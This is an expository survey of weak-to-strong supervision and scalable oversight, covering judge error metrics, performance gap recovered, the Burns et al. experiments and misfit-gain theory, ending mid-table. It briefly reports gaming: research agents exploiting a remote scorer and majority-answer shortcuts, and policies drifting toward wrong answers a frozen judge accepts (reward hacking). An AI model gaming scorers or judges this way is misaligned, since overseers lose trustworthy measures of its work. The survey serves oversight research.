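# Testing whether a weaker AI model can be trusted to supervise a stronger one

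## What it means for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one

Weak-to-strong supervision means using a less capable AI model to train or check a more capable one. The supervisor can also be a person, and much of the interest in the subject comes from that case. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, and experiments on it often use a small language model in place of the person. Developers also have a commercial reason to use weak supervisors. They improve language models by rewarding good outputs, and using a small model to judge which outputs are good costs less than collecting expert labels, which is also slow.

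In *AdvancedMathBench*, for example, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs that language models had written for university-level problems, had experts mark each one valid or invalid, and asked a range of models to do the same. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b accepted 95.2% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. It was also weak at writing proofs, solving 20.5% of the undergraduate problems and 2.2% of the doctoral ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the best model in the comparison, solved 64.5% and 48.9%.

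These figures are discouraging, but they don't settle whether the first model should grade the second. The 888 proofs are a deliberately hard sample, because Kong and colleagues kept plausible proofs that an automatic verifier could not easily judge and dropped the rest. Being bad at proving also doesn't seem to be what makes a grader lenient, since Claude Opus 4.8 solved 59.0% of the undergraduate problems but rejected even fewer of the invalid proofs, 37.9%.

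A supervisor is the model or person whose labels, scores or verdicts are used to train or check another model. A judge is a model that reads an output and decides whether it is correct, or reads two outputs and decides which is better. The generator is the model that wrote the output being judged. A gold label is a label that experimenters treat as true for a test, such as an entry in an answer key or the result of running a program against unit tests.

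Studies define "weaker" in different ways. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares the skill of its judge and generator by having each attempt the same tasks alone. On a set of logic puzzles, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5% and the generator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%. Other experiments rank models by parameter count or by how much they could improve with training, and these three measures may rank the same models differently.

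### Three jobs for a supervisor

A supervisor can label training data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had a model of half a billion parameters label which of two chat replies was better, and researchers then trained a model of four billion parameters using those labels. The larger model is the student. For comparison there is a ceiling model, which is the same large model trained on gold labels, and which shows what the student could have learned from a supervisor that made no mistakes. (The usual score, performance gap recovered, is the fraction of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers.)

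A supervisor can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind of attempt that scored well. When a language model provides the scores, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to judge a larger model's solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes became the reward. The policy was slightly worse than the judge at these problems at first, but overtook it after a little training. The design imitates a developer who uses the previous generation of a model to train the next, which Kenton and colleagues consider a natural course for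 AI development.

The remaining job is checking finished work, which involves no training, only deciding whether to accept what the generator has produced. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe the typical situation, in which a user with limited time and expertise receives an argument that they could not have produced themselves. How good a checker must be depends on how much a single verdict matters. *ProofAutoGrader*, an automatic proof grader, gave 14 models average grades that correlated with human experts' grades at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, which is more than enough for ranking models. Yet *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which reports these figures, still recommends human verification where the grade of an individual proof has to be right.

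One model can do several of these jobs. The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) supplies the reward that trains a proof generator, and it also checks finished proofs and reports flaws for the generator to repair. Checking can easily start to act like a reward, because a generator that keeps revising until the checker finds no more flaws is again searching for outputs that the checker accepts.

### Testing with hidden answers

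Researchers can count a supervisor's mistakes only on tasks with known answers. They hide the answers from the supervisor, let it label, reward or check as it would if the answers were unknown, and then score the result against them. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to measure the policy's accuracy and the judge's errors, but it had no influence on the reward.

The idea grew out of a proposal called sandwiching. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) observed that GPT-3 seemed to have learned enough about medicine to give better health advice than strangers on the internet would, but did not reliably give it. Cotra suggested placing such a model between two groups of people, one less capable at the task and one more capable, and looking for ways to help the first group reproduce the second's judgments.

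Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the sandwiching proposal into an experimental design. Non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and experts take part only afterwards, to grade the results. For a first trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with existing answer keys, a simplification that later work has relied on heavily. Participants questioned an unreliable chat assistant about exam questions, or about a long story they had five minutes to read. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial had ten participants, and the reported results exclude two who outscored the model unaided, because the model's ability no longer fell between theirs and the experts'. Most of the recent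 literature runs more or less the same experiment with a small language model in place of the non-experts.

The test is reliable only to the extent that the correct answers stay hidden. Wen and colleagues used AI agents to search for better ways of learning from weak labels, and removed every gold label from the agents' working environment. But the agents could submit predictions to a remote scorer as often as they liked, and they exploited the scores they received. On the mathematics data, they also noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, which let them do well without using the supervisor. A high score in such a test may reflect a leak and be only weak evidence about the supervision.

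Gold labels also contain errors. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, rechecked 300 answers that a judge had accepted but the answer key had marked wrong, and found that 5.7% were marked wrong because of an error in the program that extracted the final answer. When there is no answer key, some researchers use a panel of stronger models instead. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this for medical and scientific answers in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, though they call the panel a stronger reference rather than the truth.

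### Measuring a judge's errors

Suppose a test contains 80 correct proofs and 20 wrong ones, and the judge accepts 76 of the correct proofs and 12 of the wrong ones.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | Share of correct outputs that the judge accepts | 76/80 = 0.95 |
| False-positive rate | Share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts; one minus the true-negative rate | 12/20 = 0.60 |
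| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the true-positive and true-negative rates | (0.95 + 0.40)/2 = 0.675 |
| Macro-F1 | Mean of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "wrong" | (0.905 + 0.500)/2 ≈ 0.70 |
| AUC | Probability that a random correct output scores above a random wrong one | Correct outputs score 0.9 and 0.6, wrong ones 0.7 and 0.2; the correct one is ahead in 3 of 4 pairs, so 0.75 |

The F1 score for a verdict is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the verdict is right when the judge gives it) and recall (how many of the cases that deserve the verdict receive it). Here the judge rejects 12 proofs, and 8 of them are wrong, so its precision is 0.67. It catches 8 of the 20 wrong proofs, so its recall is 0.40. The F1 score for rejection is therefore 0.50.

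Plain accuracy in this example is 84%, only four points higher than a judge would score by accepting everything without reading it. That judge would have a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and a macro-F1 of 0.44. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because accuracy favours a judge that defaults to one verdict.

AUC applies to judges that give a score instead of a verdict. It doesn't depend on the threshold for accepting an answer, but the false-positive rate does. Wang sets the threshold so that the judge accepts 80% of correct answers before training begins, then records how many wrong answers the judge accepts at the same threshold.

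None of these measures gives the chance that an accepted output is correct, because that also depends on how often the generator's outputs are correct. With the rates in the example, 86% of accepted proofs are correct if four in five of the generator's proofs are correct, but with the same judge that falls to 28% if only one in five is.

Papers also differ in their terms and metrics. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses "false negative" for a flawed proof that the judge accepts, which is a false positive in the terms above. Kong and colleagues report a "Balanced F1", the harmonic mean of the true-positive and true-negative rates. On this metric gpt-oss-120b scores 55.0, while its balanced accuracy would be 67.0.

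A model's test score also depends on its prompt. In Naik and colleagues' tests on olympiad-level proofs, Qwen3.5-35B averaged 76.6% balanced accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro 87.7%, a gap of about 11 points. One stricter grading prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, more than twice that gap.

### Why a pass in one job does not carry over to another

When a judge checks finished work, each mistake affects only the piece of work being judged. A student that learns from a supervisor's labels may smooth over some of the supervisor's errors and absorb others. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ in whether the student can represent the supervisor's large errors. This is a theorem about linear learners,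 not a measurement on language models, but it shows that a supervisor's accuracy does not by itself determine the student's.

Supplying reward is a harsher test of a judge, because the policy changes in response to it. In one of Wang's experiments, a 3-billion-parameter judge scored a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on grade-school mathematics. Before training, the judge looked usable, with an AUC of 0.844 and a false-positive rate of 0.265. Late in training, the false-positive rate was 0.86, and the policy's accuracy on fresh problems had fallen from 0.33 to 0.25. The judge was frozen throughout, so the rate rose because the policy's wrong answers had become the sort the judge accepts. The judge was about six times the size of the policy, so this failure can happen even when the supervisor is larger than the model it trains.

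Picking the judge with the best test score does not solve the problem either. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small verifier, a model that compares a final answer with the answer key, and improved both its precision and recall on a fixed test. But the best policy trained with rewards from the fine-tuned verifier averaged 55.6 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for the best policy trained with the original verifier.

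A verifier can also reject too many correct answers to be good for checking finished work, yet still be useful as a reward in training. In tests by Huang and colleagues, rule-based verifiers, which match answers to the key with handwritten rules, rejected about 14% of correct answers because the format was unfamiliar. Even so, a policy's score rose from 41.0 to 55.0 on the same benchmarks when it was trained with one such verifier. Almost everything these verifiers accept is correct, which matters more in training than the correct answers they reject. Elasky and colleagues point out that a false positive trains the policy to treat flawed reasoning as acceptable, while a false negative only withholds reward from a good answer.

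### The argument for trust

When people say that a judge can be trusted as a supervisor, they are usually inferring this from a test result. The full argument needs seven premises.

1. The judge is accurate on tasks with known answers.
2. Its errors do not get worse when it judges the outputs of stronger models.
3. Its accuracy carries over to new domains, meaning kinds of task other than those used to tune it.
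4. Its accuracy carries over to agents built on unseen backbones. An agent is a language model (the backbone) inside a scaffold of tools and prompts that lets it act over many steps.
5. What a student learns from the judge's labels is the intended task and not the judge's mistakes.
6. The judge's accuracy survives training against it.
7. Results on checkable tasks hold for tasks that nobody can check.

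Each premise can fail while the other six hold. Some jobs don't need all seven. For example, a judge that only checks finished work doesn't need premises 5 and 6, as long as nobody feeds its verdicts back to the generator.

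## Performance gap recovered and the weak-to-strong curve

The standard test of what a student learns from weak labels comes from an experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), which OpenAI researchers made public in 2023. The paper studies how people might train models more capable than themselves, using small language models in place of the people.

### The experiment

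1. They split a dataset in half and fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the gold labels of one half. This model became the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled the other half, which it had not seen. On most tasks its labels were probabilities, such as an 80% chance that an answer is correct.
3. They fine-tuned the student, a larger pretrained model, on these weak labels alone.
4. They fine-tuned the ceiling model, another copy of the larger model, on gold labels.
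5. They compared the scores of all three models on test questions with gold labels.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

The third step doesn't show the student which labels are wrong. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would get the same score as the supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would score higher, because a large pretrained model has probably already learned much of what a task requires, and the weak labels may only need to elicit that knowledge.

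They summarise the comparison as performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0%, and one that matches the ceiling gets 100%.

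### What the curves looked like

Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment for many pairs of models and plotted the results against the student's pretraining compute, with a separate curve for each supervisor. Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the shapes of the curves varied greatly between types of task.

For language tasks, the researchers took 22 public datasets on subjects such as commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment, and turned each into yes-or-no questions. Even very weak supervisors gave a PGR above 20%, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. PGR rose with the size of the supervisor and with the size of the student. The second trend is more encouraging for anyone who can't change the supervisor.

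On chess puzzles, by contrast, where the model had to find the best move, PGR for a given supervisor fell as the student grew. It could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero and accuracy stayed flat as the student grew. Because the pretraining data included chess games, the models could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning, and some students did worse after training by a much weaker supervisor than they had before it.

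Of the three tasks, reward modelling gave the worst results and is the closest to how developers train chatbots. The models had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies a human labeller preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the student and its supervisor were fairly close in size.

Burns and colleagues then looked for ways to stop students from copying errors. Their best method on the language tasks was a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own predictions:

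$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat{f})$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a bad prediction. $f$ is the student's predicted probability, $\hat{f}$ is that probability rounded to yes or no, and $f_w$ is the supervisor's label. The second term rewards confident predictions, even ones that disagree with the supervisor's label. Its weight, α, grows over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

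With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The researchers had balanced the datasets to contain equal numbers of each answer, and the method made use of this by setting the rounding threshold so that half the predictions in each batch came out as "yes". They found that this mattered little for most pairs of models but made a significant difference in a few settings.

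On chess, training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, kept the accuracy curve rising where it had previously flattened. The same method gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling. Training the student first on the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without the ratings, did help with reward modelling, raising PGR by roughly 10 to 20%.

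### A replication with open models

OpenAI has not released the models in these experiments, so outsiders could not repeat them exactly. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the language tasks with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. Because it used only this pair, the results give one point per dataset instead of a curve. The group used the original 22 datasets, one of them in two versions, and added two more, for a total of 25. On four of these, the supervisor, student and ceiling model all scored above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21.

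EleutherAI computed PGR from AUC rather than accuracy, so its values are not directly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues. Both found that students tend to beat their supervisors on tasks like these, which makes PGR positive.

None of EleutherAI's attempts to improve on ordinary training helped consistently. EleutherAI had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the result, and did this twice. It tried three modified loss functions. It also fitted simple classifiers to the strong model's internal activations and used them either to replace the weak labels or to discard the 10% of examples where classifier and supervisor disagreed most. The confidence loss did best, beating plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.135 on a t-test and 0.079 on a Wilcoxon test).

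This doesn't contradict the jump from 25% to nearly 80%, because Burns and colleagues saw large benefits only with far bigger gaps between the models. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Another possibility is that testing one pair of models on 21 datasets missed a modest improvement. Because results varied so much between datasets, EleutherAI thinks anyone relying on weak labels would still need some that are more reliable to check whether the method had worked.

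### Two differences from real supervision

Burns and colleagues name two reasons why their experiment could make weak supervision look better than it will turn out to be.

Future models may find human errors easy to imitate. A model trained on a great deal of human writing will be good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, and it can lower its training loss by reproducing those mistakes. The students in the experiment copied some errors, but larger students copied fewer than smaller ones. There is little reason to expect this pattern to hold for a superhuman model with human supervisors.

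As an extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's verdict into every question, so that the student could simply copy it. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 80% to 4.6%, with an uncertainty of 10.8 points. A real student would not be given the supervisor's answer, but the good results on language tasks clearly depend on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy. A LessWrong post also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, written for a discussion in November 2025, adds that copying should become easier if the student's pretraining data contains text from the supervisor. Recent web pages seem more likely to include such text.

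The other difference is that the student's pretraining data may already contain human supervision for the task. Many people on online forums answer science questions much like those in the test. Nobody has written down answers to questions beyond human ability, so the student would have to get that knowledge from somewhere else, and a few labels might not be enough to bring it out.

Burns and colleagues tested this by having AlexNet, an early image classifier, label photographs for two DINO networks, which had learned from images without labels. The DINO networks still recovered 57.8% and 41.5% of the performance gap, so the effect doesn't depend on labelled examples in pretraining.

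Weak-to-strong generalization seems to depend on pretraining, at least in language models. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran reward-modelling tests on 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive points during pretraining. Students built on the earliest snapshots failed to beat supervisors of about one billion parameters. Students built on later snapshots did beat them, and then the improvement levelled off.

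### Where PGR goes wrong

PGR becomes erratic when the gap in its denominator is small. Suppose the supervisor scores 70.0%, the ceiling model 70.1% and the student 71.5%. PGR is then 1.5 divided by 0.1, or 1,500%. On a test of 1,000 questions, that 0.1-point gap is a single question. If the ceiling model had missed one more question, PGR would be undefined, and if it had missed two more, PGR would be −1,500%. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a PGR of 1,537.5%, with a warning about small gaps.

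PGR is not much more reliable when the gap is two points. Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the student 71% and the ceiling 72%, again on 1,000 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the models' mistakes were independent, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 2.0 points, as large as the gap itself. In practice all three models answer the same questions, which reduces this error. If two models disagree on 10% of the questions, the standard error of their difference is about 1.0 point. That is still half the gap, so the PGR of 50% could easily have come out near 0% or 100%. Reducing the PGR's standard error to 10 percentage points would take roughly 20,000 questions.

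In general, converting a student's score to PGR divides the score's uncertainty by the performance gap. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports one student's accuracy as 0.775 ± 0.009 and its PGR as 0.421 ± 0.042. The gap was about 0.21, so the error bar on PGR was nearly five times as wide as the one on accuracy. With a gap of 0.02, it would be fifty times as wide.

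A badly trained ceiling model inflates PGR too. In the example with scores of 60, 70 and 80, suppose the researchers stop training the ceiling model too early and it only reaches 72%. The student is as good as before, but its PGR rises from 50% to 83%. A high PGR therefore means little unless the researchers seriously tried to get the best out of the strong model when they trained the ceiling. In their reward modelling experiments, Burns and colleagues found that extra training on conversations improved the ceiling model as well as the student, so they gave it to both before computing PGR.

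A student may be able to outperform even a well-trained ceiling model. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), supervisors averaged 79.2%, students 82.5% and ceiling models 86.3% across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, a PGR of about 46%. But the supervisors correctly answered some questions that the ceiling models missed. A student that combined the knowledge of both would score 89.2%, and the actual students recovered 33% of the gap between the supervisors' score and that higher limit.

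The study also breaks down the students' remaining errors, which PGR cannot show. Students answered 71.9% of questions correctly where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, but only 42.2% where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong. Two students could have the same PGR and very different figures here. If the student is going to be a safety classifier, it matters a lot whether its remaining errors are scattered or all concern the same kind of dangerous request.

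PGR also doesn't show the student's absolute accuracy. If the supervisor scores 96% and the ceiling is 98%, a student that scores 97% has a PGR of 50%. A student that scores 50% has the same PGR when the supervisor scores 20% and the ceiling is 80%, even though it is wrong half the time.

### Raw gain and the student's starting point

A simple precaution is to report the raw gain, meaning the student's score minus the supervisor's, alongside PGR, as Le and colleagues do. Raw gain doesn't become extreme when the gap is small, but it doesn't show how much there was to gain. The two measures can rank students differently. In the image experiment, the larger network improved on AlexNet by 7.6 points and the smaller one by 4.1, but the smaller one had a higher PGR (57.8% against 41.5%) because its ceiling was much lower. Someone choosing a classifier would want the larger network, while PGR is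 more useful to a researcher who wants to know how much of a model's ability the labels failed to bring out.

Neither measure accounts for how good the student was before training. This matters in a study of mathematical reasoning that appeared in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned larger models on mathematics solutions written by small models that had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. According to the abstract, this recovers close to 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning.

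The formula behind that figure has the same form as PGR, but its ceiling is the larger model after reinforcement learning, where Burns and colleagues would use the larger model fine-tuned on gold labels. A value of 94% therefore means that copying a small model's solutions worked nearly as well as an expensive training method, not that the student learned 94% of what it could have learned from perfect labels.

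The result also comes from a single pair of models on one benchmark, the MATH set of competition problems. Yuan and colleagues had used the answer key to discard every solution with a wrong final answer. When they kept all the solutions, as a developer without an answer key would have to, the figure dropped to 57.5%. Training on the wrong solutions alone still helped, raising the same student's average over five benchmarks from 30.7% to 43.8%, compared with 45.6% for all solutions and 50.8% for the correct ones.

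The scores below are from the same study, with supervisor and student sizes in billions of parameters. AMC is a set of 40 problems from an American mathematics competition.

| Pair and training data | Supervisor | Student before | Student after | Ceiling | Gap recovered | Gain over supervisor | Gain over own start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 → 7, MATH, correct solutions | 59.0 | 60.2 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 94.3% | +20.0 | +18.8 |
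| 1.5 → 7, MATH, all solutions | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 80.2 | 57.5% | +12.2 | +11.0 |
| 0.5 → 7, MATH, all solutions | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 80.2 | 41.3% | +19.8 | −8.2 |
| 7 → 14, AMC, all solutions | 65.0 | 35.0 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 150% | −7.5 | +22.5 |

Training with the 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor made the student more than eight points worse. But because the supervisor was so poor, the gap recovered is still a respectable 41.3%, and the gain over the supervisor is almost as large as in the 94% case.

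On AMC, the supervisor solved 26 problems, the ceiling model 24 and the student 23. The formula gives 150% even though the student did worst, because the numerator and denominator are both negative. Training raised the student's score from 35.0% to 57.5%, but we can see this improvement only by comparing the student with its own starting point.

The strong model may not have needed the weak supervisor at all. In most of these experiments the supervisor learned from gold labels, which a developer could give directly to the strong model. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines an "outperforming ratio", which compares the student's error with that of the strong model trained on the few gold labels available. If the student does worse, the developer should skip the weak supervisor, which also saves computation. Burns and colleagues also found that, for their largest models, a prompt containing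 five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on weak labels, although the confidence loss generally did better than either.

### How to read a weak-to-strong curve

A weak-to-strong curve varies the strength of either the student or the supervisor and holds the other fixed. Varying the student shows whether one supervisor stays useful as models improve, which is what matters if the supervisor is a person. Yuan and colleagues varied the supervisor to see how much a better one helps a student of 32 billion parameters. Replacing a supervisor of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion improved the student's MATH performance by 11.4%, but a 32-billion-parameter supervisor added only another 0.4%.

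PGR is hard to compare across supervisors because a better supervisor shrinks the gap. With the ceiling at 80%, a student at 70% under a supervisor at 60% has a PGR of 50%, and so does a student at 79% under a supervisor at 78%. A plot of PGR against supervisor accuracy would be flat between these two points, even though the student improved by nine points. It would also be mostly noise for the strongest supervisors, where the gap is smallest.

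Researchers measure strength on the curve's axis in different ways. Burns and colleagues use pretraining compute, while many others use parameter count. Under EleutherAI's rough assumption that training data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a 16-fold difference in size between EleutherAI's two models would be a 256-fold difference in compute. Yao and colleagues keep the student's parameter count fixed and vary only how far its pretraining has progressed.

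A supervisor can be smaller than its student but better at the task. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the smaller supervisors, once fine-tuned, scored about four points higher than the students did before training. A more accurate supervisor doesn't always teach better, either. On AMC, a reasoning-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 27.5%, while a 32-billion-parameter model without that training scored 42.5%. But a student trained on the smaller model's solutions reached 71.2% on MATH, compared with 67.2% for one trained on the larger model's.

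A flat accuracy line can only be interpreted alongside the ceiling. If the ceiling rises while the student's line stays flat, as with the smallest supervisors in chess, then larger models have abilities that the weak labels fail to bring out. If the ceiling is also flat, the task may have no room left for improvement, and the curve is little help in judging supervision. Yao and colleagues' main plot shows the student and the supervisor but not the ceiling, so either explanation could account for the levelling-off there. They attribute it to errors in the weak labels, as their theoretical model predicts. When the ceiling is rising, a flat PGR line is a better result than a flat accuracy line, because it means that the student is improving in proportion to the ceiling's rise.

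PGR can also fall while the student improves. For example, with a supervisor fixed at 60% accuracy, a small student might reach 66% with a ceiling of 70%, and a large one 72% with a ceiling of 90%. PGR drops from 60% to 40%, although the large student is six points more accurate. In chess, PGR fell largely because students' accuracy levelled off while the ceiling kept rising. A drop in the student's accuracy is more worrying, but it should still be compared with the ceiling, because on some of the 22 language datasets larger models eventually did worse even when trained on gold labels.

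Every point on a curve also depends on when training stopped. In reward modelling, when the gap between models was large, students' accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as they began to fit the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to PGR in reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks. Finding that moment requires gold labels, so a curve that relies on it shows better results than anyone could achieve on a task where the correct answers are unknown.

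The number of weak labels matters for much the same reason. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, ordinary training should lead the student to imitate its weak supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds for an intermediate number of labels. It also cites earlier language-model experiments in which adding more labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student had much more capacity than its supervisor. A curve measured with 10,000 labels is therefore a poor guide to results with ten million.

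The LessWrong post predicts a similar collapse as the gap between the models widens, because a strong enough student should eventually learn the supervisor's errors. If that is right, even a curve that rises across every pair of models tested so far will turn down at some point, and its shape before then may not show where.

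## Why a supervisor's accuracy does not settle what the student learns

Students often beat their supervisors because they can't reproduce some of the supervisors' mistakes. Suppose the right answers lie on a straight line, the student can only learn straight lines, and two supervisors are equally accurate. The first supervisor's labels scatter above and below the right line, so the student's best fit runs close to that line and most of the error disappears. The second supervisor's labels lie on a line that is slightly too steep, and the student learns that line, including its errors.

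A supervisor's errors are either inherited, meaning the student can represent them and therefore learns them, or filtered, meaning the student can't represent them and leaves them out.

### The misfit-gain identity

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a formula for tasks where the answer is a number. They measure error as the mean squared difference from the truth. The misfit is the mean squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. Their main theorem is

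$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the student's misfit to the supervisor's labels is 2, the student's error is at most 3. The improvement comes from the student's failure to fit its training labels, which would normally look like a bad sign. Computing the misfit doesn't require gold labels.

In the proof, each possible set of predictions is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the mean squared difference between their predictions. The sets of predictions the student could learn form a region that also contains the truth, and training moves the student to the point in that region nearest the supervisor. If the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees.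 By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from student to supervisor and from student to truth. For a linear student the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the gain equals the misfit.

The theorem assumes squared error, a convex set of functions for the student, a true function that belongs to this set, and enough labels to find the best fit. It assumes nothing about the supervisor. The convexity condition holds when developers train only the last linear layer of a pretrained network. It doesn't generally hold for full fine-tuning, which gave Burns and colleagues better results.

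Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. A second theorem allows for limited data and for a true function that the student can closely approximate but not represent exactly, though this adds error terms. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with the usual cross-entropy loss. It also replaces the convexity assumption with mixtures of several strong models, which adds an error that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows.

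Charikar and colleagues tested the formula on predictions of molecular properties, with a pretrained transformer as the student and eight much smaller ones as supervisors. On one dataset, they ranked the resulting students by the supervisor's error minus the misfit, and the top-ranked student had the lowest true error. That error was 1.07, above the simple formula's limit of 0.90, so the extra terms mattered. The ranking also requires the supervisor's error, which nobody can measure without gold labels.

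The formula fails badly when the student is the worse model. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two roles in simulations, the misfit matched how far the student fell short of its supervisor. A large misfit can therefore mean either that the student didn't copy the supervisor's mistakes or that it failed to learn what the supervisor got right.

### Same supervisor error, different students

Li and Cai separate these two possibilities for students that learn linearly, without assuming that the student can represent the truth. They use three equations:

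- supervisor's error = inherited error + filtered error
- student's error = ceiling error + inherited error
- gain = filtered error − ceiling error

The ceiling error is the error the same student would still make if it were trained on gold labels. The student avoids the filtered error but adds the ceiling error, so it beats the supervisor only if the filtered error is larger.

This explains why, in the earlier example, equally accurate supervisors have students with different errors. The supervisor's error has a large component of 4 and a small component of 1, and the ceiling error is 2.

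| Case | Inherited | Filtered | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student can't represent the large component | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | +2 |
| Student can represent the large component | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | −1 |

PGR, computed from these errors, would be 67% in the first case and −33% in the second.

A more accurate supervisor can produce a less accurate student. Suppose a supervisor has an error of 3 and the student inherits all of it, ending up with an error of 5. If the same student instead learns from a supervisor with an error of 7 but filters out 6 of it, the student's error is only 3. Combining several supervisors and giving the most accurate ones the most weight can cause the same problem. Li and Cai prove that the resulting student's error above the ceiling can be any number of times larger than with the best weights.

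It is unclear how often this happens with real supervisors, which Li and Cai leave to future work. In their simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when the errors had more structure.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

The split into inherited and filtered error is hard to use because developers can't measure it without gold labels. Li and Cai show this limitation with an example that needs only arithmetic.

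Three independent coin flips, u, z and v, describe each input, and each flip is +1 or −1. The mean square of au + bz + cv is then a² + b² + c², because the cross terms average out to zero. There are two supervisors:

$$g_1 = 2u + z + v \qquad\qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v$$

The student can use u and z but not v. It learns 2u + z from the first supervisor and −2u + z from the second. The truth is u/2 + v in world A and −(u/2 + v) in world B.

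In world A, supervisor 1 differs from the truth by 1.5u + z, so its error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Its student differs from the truth by 1.5u + z − v, so the student's error is 4.25. The student does worse because it ignores v, which the supervisor had exactly right. In world B, supervisor 1 differs from the truth by 2.5u + z + 2v, so its error is 11.25. Its student differs by 2.5u + z + v, so the student's error is only 8.25, because it ignores v and the supervisor had the wrong sign on v.

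| World | Supervisor | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| A | 2 | 11.25 | 8.25 | +3 |
| B | 1 | 11.25 | 8.25 | +3 |
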